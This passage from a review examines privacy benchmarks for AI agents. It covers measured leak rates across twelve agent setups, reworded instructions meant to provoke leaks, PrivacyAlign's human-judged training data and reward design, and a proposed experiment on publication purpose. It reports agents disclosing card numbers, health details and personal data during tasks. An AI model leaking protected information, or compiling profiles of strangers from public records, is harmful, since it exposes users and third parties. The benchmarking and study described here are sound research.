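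The test covered twelve agents, each a combination of a model and the software that runs it. The best, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, leaked protected information in 32.5% of tasks, and the worst, Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software, did so in 94.4%. Running each task five times raised the rates by 4 to 19 percentage points. The same model's rate could differ by more than 10 percentage points depending on the software running it.

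Agents probably leak less often in everyday use than in this test, because Guo and colleagues rewrote the instructions using ten patterns drawn from earlier leaks, such as asking for a briefing that makes sense without any other document. The rewritten instructions encourage extra detail, though they never ask for protected information and the agent can finish the task without it. The test is therefore better for comparing agents than for estimating how often they leak in normal use.

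On average, agents leaked credit card details in 17% of cases and Social Security numbers in 29%, but booking details in 77% and personal preferences in 85%. Part of this difference is sensible, because a thief can do more with a card number than with someone's preference for aisle seats. But it also suggests that the models mainly protect information that looks sensitive by itself. Considering why information was published helps most with facts that look ordinary, such as the name of the person who signed for a restaurant inspection, and agents may handle these facts worst.

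### Training on people's judgements

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, June 2026) asked 599 people, instead of a model, what counts as a leak. For each scenario, annotators compared two messages that an agent might send. They marked whether each message leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed, chose the one they preferred, and explained why. The dataset contains 1,350 pairs of messages and 3,516 annotations.

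Two annotators agreed 78% of the time on whether a message was a leak. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.56, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Tamber and colleagues had kept only pairs in which three models all judged at least one message to be a leak, so agreement would probably be lower on unscreened cases.

Tamber and colleagues then used the annotations to train small models. A judge model compares several new answers to the same scenario, two at a time, and scores each comparison from −2 to +2. The judge's input includes what people said about the original pair of messages and why. Reinforcement learning then makes the small model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. They report strong gains on their own test and on existing ones.

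CI-RL, an earlier method that Lan and colleagues published in 2025, uses a simpler reward. According to Tamber and colleagues, it checks whether the model's output contains items from a list of required text and a list of restricted text. This check takes little compute and is consistent, but it can miss a paraphrase. For example, a model could leave out the word "chemotherapy" and still mention the user's appointments at a cancer clinic. A judge given people's reasons is more likely to catch this, though those people may disagree with each other.

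### Do the tests measure contextual integrity?

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on language models often uses the name of contextual integrity without the substance of the theory. They checked nine earlier studies against four of its principles:

- privacy means the appropriate flow of information;
- norms determine which flows are appropriate;
- a description of a flow needs all five parameters;
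- a flow that breaks a norm needs an ethical evaluation.

Seven of the nine studies used all five parameters of contextual integrity. Only one treated privacy as the appropriate flow of information, while the others measured something else, such as leaks of sensitive data or breaches of law. All nine used substitutes for norms, and none carried out the ethical evaluation.

Laws and people's stated preferences are the usual substitutes for social norms in judging data use, but both can mislead. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Preferences can mislead because norms also serve society as a whole. Many city clerks would probably prefer to have their salaries taken offline, but that wouldn't show that the city was wrong to publish them.

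The same objection applies to the newer tests. CIMemories relies on a model that imitates three attitudes to privacy, AgentCIScope adds the text of laws and privacy policies, and PrivacyAlign collects preferences. Tamber and colleagues would reject the objection because they think human judgement partly defines what a privacy violation is. Surveys can't settle this disagreement, since the two sides disagree about what survey answers are evidence of.

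The objection has limited force for most of the private data in these tests. People can tell without further analysis that a landlord has no use for a tenant's medical history. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu themselves say that the flaws do not make the existing work obsolete. But the objection is much stronger for public records, where there is often no settled norm. In those cases the theory requires an evaluation, which an answer key based on first reactions would skip.

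Another criticism is that models change their answers when a question is reworded or its options are reordered, and none of the nine studies controlled for either. The newer work is somewhat more careful. CIMemories and AgentCIScope repeat their prompts, AgentCIScope also varies the wording of its tasks, and PrivacyAlign shows its judge each pair of answers in both orders.

### An experiment on publication purpose

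CIMemories, AgentCIScope and PrivacyAlign concern what an assistant should pass on from its memory or the user's accounts. Some of this information describes other people, such as the job candidate, but the user already has access to it. With public records, the user often wants to learn about a stranger from a source anyone may read. A model that never leaks its user's diagnosis might therefore still compile a stranger's weekly timetable from public records.

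Tran and colleagues varied the purposes of the data's recipients, not those of a publisher. To isolate the effect of publication purpose, an experimenter would have to keep the data and the request the same and change only the reason for publishing.

Suppose an experimenter invents a city's list of home-repair grant recipients, with their names, streets and grant amounts. Because the list is invented, a model can't rely on what it knows about a real one. In one version, the city publishes the list so that residents can check who gets public money. In another, the city publishes it so that builders can confirm a customer has a grant before starting work. A third version gives no reason. The licence and the law are the same in all three.

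The model then receives one of two requests. A reporter wants to know whether any council members' relatives received grants, which fits the first purpose but not the second. A roofing firm wants to check three named customers, which fits the second but not the first. The four positions on purpose predict different results:

| Position | If the purpose fits, compared with no stated reason | If it doesn't fit | Once the prompt describes the likely harm |
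|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose is irrelevant | No change | No change | No change |
| Purpose is evidence | More help | Less help | Both effects disappear |
| Licensing use | More help | No change | The extra help remains |
| Restricting use | No change | Less help | The reduction remains |

The experimenter needs the version with no stated reason to tell whether a fitting purpose made the model more helpful or a mismatched one made it less helpful.

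Some prompts would also describe the likely harm, to separate the evidence view from the licensing and restricting uses. They might mention, for example, that an earlier release of the same list caused no trouble. Suppose a model checks the roofing firm's customers in 90% of runs when the city gives no reason for publishing the list, and in 60% when the city says it is for public scrutiny. If the 60% rises to about 90% once the prompt mentions the earlier release, the model was treating purpose as evidence of risk. If it stays at 60%, the model was counting the mismatch itself as a reason not to help.

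Counting only refusals would miss good answers that give the user part of what they asked for. Graders who don't know which version the model saw should record whether it helped fully, narrowed its help or refused, and whether a narrowed answer was still useful. The experimenter should also reword and repeat each prompt.

People could rate the same scenarios, and the sample should include some who have received such grants, since they have more to lose than other residents. If ratings varied as much as they did in Tran and colleagues' study, each version would need about 960 people, giving one rating each, for an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference between two versions.

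A fourth version would test whether a publisher can avoid scrutiny by stating a narrow purpose, as in the example of the police complaint records. In this version, the city publishes the list only "to help residents understand how grants work", which doesn't cover looking for favouritism. An assistant should be just as willing to search the list for council members' relatives as it would be if the city gave no reason.
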